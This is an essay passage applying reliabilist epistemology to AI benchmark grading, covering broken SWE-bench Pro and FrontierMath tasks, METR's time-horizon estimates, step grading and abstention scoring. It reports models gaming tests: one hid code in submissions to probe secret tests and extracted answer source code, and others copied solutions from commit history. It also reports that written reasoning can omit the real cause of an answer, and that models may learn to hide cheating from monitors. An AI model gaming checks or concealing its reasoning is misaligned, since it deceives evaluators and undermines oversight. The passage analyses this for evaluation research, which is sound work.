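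OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

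The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of them, even if it passed every sound task. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Copying may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

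This audit also compares model graders with experts. In 74 per cent of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1 per cent. OpenAI takes this difference as a sign that the agents were conservative. The 74 per cent agreement may overstate how well the agents would do alone, because a researcher had reviewed their findings and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

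FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, each with an answer that a program can check. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, describes an update of 12 June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Errors can lie outside the answer key. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January it had found a fault in the program that checked the answers to one problem and another fault in the statement of a second problem. When Epoch re-marked the old answers to the problem with the faulty checker, it found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it.

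All the models' scores rose after the June update, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So whether the old version was reliable depends on what belief someone formed from it. It was poor for judging how much mathematics a model could do, but fairly good for judging which of two models could do more.

### Could the earlier graders have known?

People who believed the old scores were often relying on faulty tests, but that alone doesn't make them blameworthy. Goldman counted a badly formed belief as weakly justified if the believer didn't think her method unreliable and had no way of finding out, either by a reliable check or by one she trusted. He excused his astrology believer because finding the flaws was "beyond his intellectual scope", as Mattey quotes him. The engineers and mathematicians who built these benchmarks were capable of finding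 the flaws in them, so they don't have that excuse.

The reviewers had not been careless, though. To make SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, looking for the same kinds of fault that later turned up, and kept 500. The reviewers could have found the fault with "get_annotation" by comparing the test with the description, since the name appeared only in the test.

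They lacked a sign of where to look. The later audit got this from o3's failures, and OpenAI did not release o3 until 2025. OpenAI says such flaws were "previously costly or impractical to find at scale". The verdict depends on which adjective applies, because a merely costly check was available to a company that could afford it, whereas an impractical one may not have been available to anyone.

The builders of SWE-bench Verified have more trouble meeting the condition about trusted checks. OpenAI trusted expert review, and a more thorough review, with six people examining each problem and looking at failed solutions, would have made it doubt the tests. If a believer must have used every check she trusts as thoroughly as she could, the builders fail the condition, but so would nearly everyone, because there is almost always time to look again. On a more reasonable reading, the condition covers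 only checks that she could make without much more effort than the matter seemed to deserve. The builders probably met that condition, at least until models began to solve problems that should have been impossible.

Epoch's case is easier to excuse in one way. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. Before the 2026 audit, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed 10 per cent. The true share was over 40 per cent.

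If Epoch had extended its second review to the whole benchmark, it would presumably have found errors in about 5 per cent of the problems and felt reassured. This makes it similar to the astrology believer, whose trusted authorities supported his method. Unlike those authorities, Epoch published its error rate and paid people to find mistakes.

The belief behind OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI had just shown that tests written for real code changes often reject correct solutions, and SWE-bench Pro also drew its tasks from real code changes. The company had looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training, and it warned that the benchmark was "not perfect", but it did not mention an audit of the tests in its announcement. It had just used a reliable method of finding this fault on a similar benchmark, so it is hard to see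 how that check could have been unavailable.

### When a model cheats

Sometimes a score depends on a decision that could not be settled by auditing the tests. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

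Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

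| How METR treats attempts that involve cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows.

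If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model got a result that the tests accepted. A submission that contains the expected answer may well be correct, so in one sense this score measures truth. If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model solved the task by the rules. A developer wants to know how often Sol would complete a similar task with no hidden answer to copy, and neither score measures exactly that. A model that copied the answer might have been able to work it out honestly.

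That is an argument for leaving the cheating out, but METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rises to more than a year of continuous work. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend.

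This case raises the generality problem for reliabilism. Sol's process can be described as "getting code past the tests in METR's environment" or as "writing code that does what the task asks", and the two differ greatly in reliability. The purpose of the test gives a reason to prefer the second, narrower description. However, METR has to detect the cheating before it can apply that description, and it thinks the cheating rate it observes depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

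### Grading the steps

A grader who reads the working can catch a model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions to mathematics problems. One grader learned from whether the final answers were right, and the other from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. The researchers gave each grader many solutions to each problem and took the one it rated highest. The step grader's choices had the right final answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other grader.

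The experiment showed that attention to steps helps a grader find true answers, but the researchers used the final answers to decide which grader was better, so it didn't show that the chosen solutions were sound throughout. The test is sensible if one values sound steps as a means to truth. It won't satisfy a mathematician, because a flawed proof leaves a theorem unproved even if the theorem is true.

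Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, graded proofs more as a journal would. They gave four AI systems ten problems from the contributors' own research and published the referees' reports along with the solutions. Nature reported that this was the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The systems did not solve problems as well as top mathematicians.

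The referees could call a solution flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or fit for rejection. Harvard FAS notes that a solution might need minor revisions because of mathematical errors or inadequate citations. A sound proof could therefore lose marks for failing to credit an earlier paper, which matters to a journal but does not affect whether the theorem is true. A reader who wants to know only whether a proof is sound has to read the reports behind the grade.

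Such grading takes a lot of expert time, and a program can do part of it. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a proof written in it passes or fails a mechanical check of every step. This comes closer than any other method to grading soundness alone, but it guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. For a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 statements from an existing collection and had AI translate the other 18 into Lean. Epoch warned that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. If a translation left out a condition, a model could give a sound proof of a statement that differs from the original conjecture.

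### Stated reasons and real causes

A model can print sound steps for an answer it reached in some other way, much as the physician might have read the textbook but believed in the powder because of a dream.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are old now, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The design still shows why reading the steps is not enough, because a grader who saw only the written reasoning could have accepted every line without knowing that the hint had decided the answer.

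A model's written reasoning can also reveal the real cause of its success. OpenAI learned how GPT-5.2 knew about "edit_only" because the model mentioned the release notes in its reasoning. A grader who looked only at the test result would have recorded an ordinary success.

How long this will last depends partly on training. METR notes with approval that OpenAI does not train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The worry is the same as with the judge in the worked example. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or may only stop mentioning it, and the grader's score improves either way. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

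How a model arrived at an answer doesn't always matter to the reader. A mathematician who follows a sound proof has her own reason to believe the theorem, even if the model copied the proof or produced it by chance. But a physician who reads a model's argument for a diagnosis can check that the symptoms fit, but not that the argument covers every other possible explanation, so she relies partly on the model's record of accuracy. If the model based the diagnosis on the hospital's name on the scan, that record may not carry over to her patient, however good the argument looks.

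### Scoring "I don't know"

All these grades assume that the model gives an answer. A model could instead say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks score this no higher than a wrong answer. Epoch's instructions for FrontierMath, for instance, offer one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer. Epoch designed the problems so that a blind guess has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right, but even a guess with a 1 in 200 chance has a higher expected score than no answer.

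Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Developers choose and train models to do well on the main benchmarks, and if those benchmarks count "I don't know" as a failure, models that guess will score higher. They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the penalty in advance.

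The arithmetic is the same as for Goldman's trade-off between truth and error. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the more cautious model leaves them blank.

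| Model | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty, the guesser scores 10 points higher than the cautious model, even though 30 per cent of its answers are false and all the answers the cautious model gives are true. Someone who believes every answer she gets would be better off with the cautious model. The guesser may be more useful to a programmer who can test each suggestion in a second, so the size of the penalty should depend on how people will use the answers.

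A penalty works only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. If a model is 80 per cent confident in a group of answers of which only 60 per cent are true, it follows the rule correctly by answering, since its confidence is above the 75 per cent threshold. But it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer (0.6 − 3 × 0.4), because the score depends on how many of the answers are true.

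Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, had proposed a different way to decide when a system should withhold judgment. They argued that high average accuracy does not justify relying on a particular prediction, because a classifier can still do very badly on unusual cases. Their classifier finds the training examples most similar to the new case, both in the raw data and in the network's internal representation. If all of these examples have the predicted label, it reports "I know". If they have several labels, including the predicted one, it reports "I may know". If it finds no nearby examples, or none that support the prediction, it reports "I don't know".

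The classifier's output depends on how near an example must be to count as a neighbour. If the limit is very strict, the classifier finds no neighbours and always outputs "I don't know", while a very loose limit gives every case neighbours with every label, so the output is always "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the limit that produced the most "I know" outputs, since accuracy on those cases stayed high across a wide range of limits in their illustration.

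For a reliabilist, this amounts to replacing the classifier's overall record with its record on similar cases, which is usually a better guide to the case at hand. The labels on those similar cases also come from a grader. If the radiologists who labelled the training images mistook one disease for another, the classifier will find many neighbours whose labels match its wrong diagnosis, and it will output "I know".
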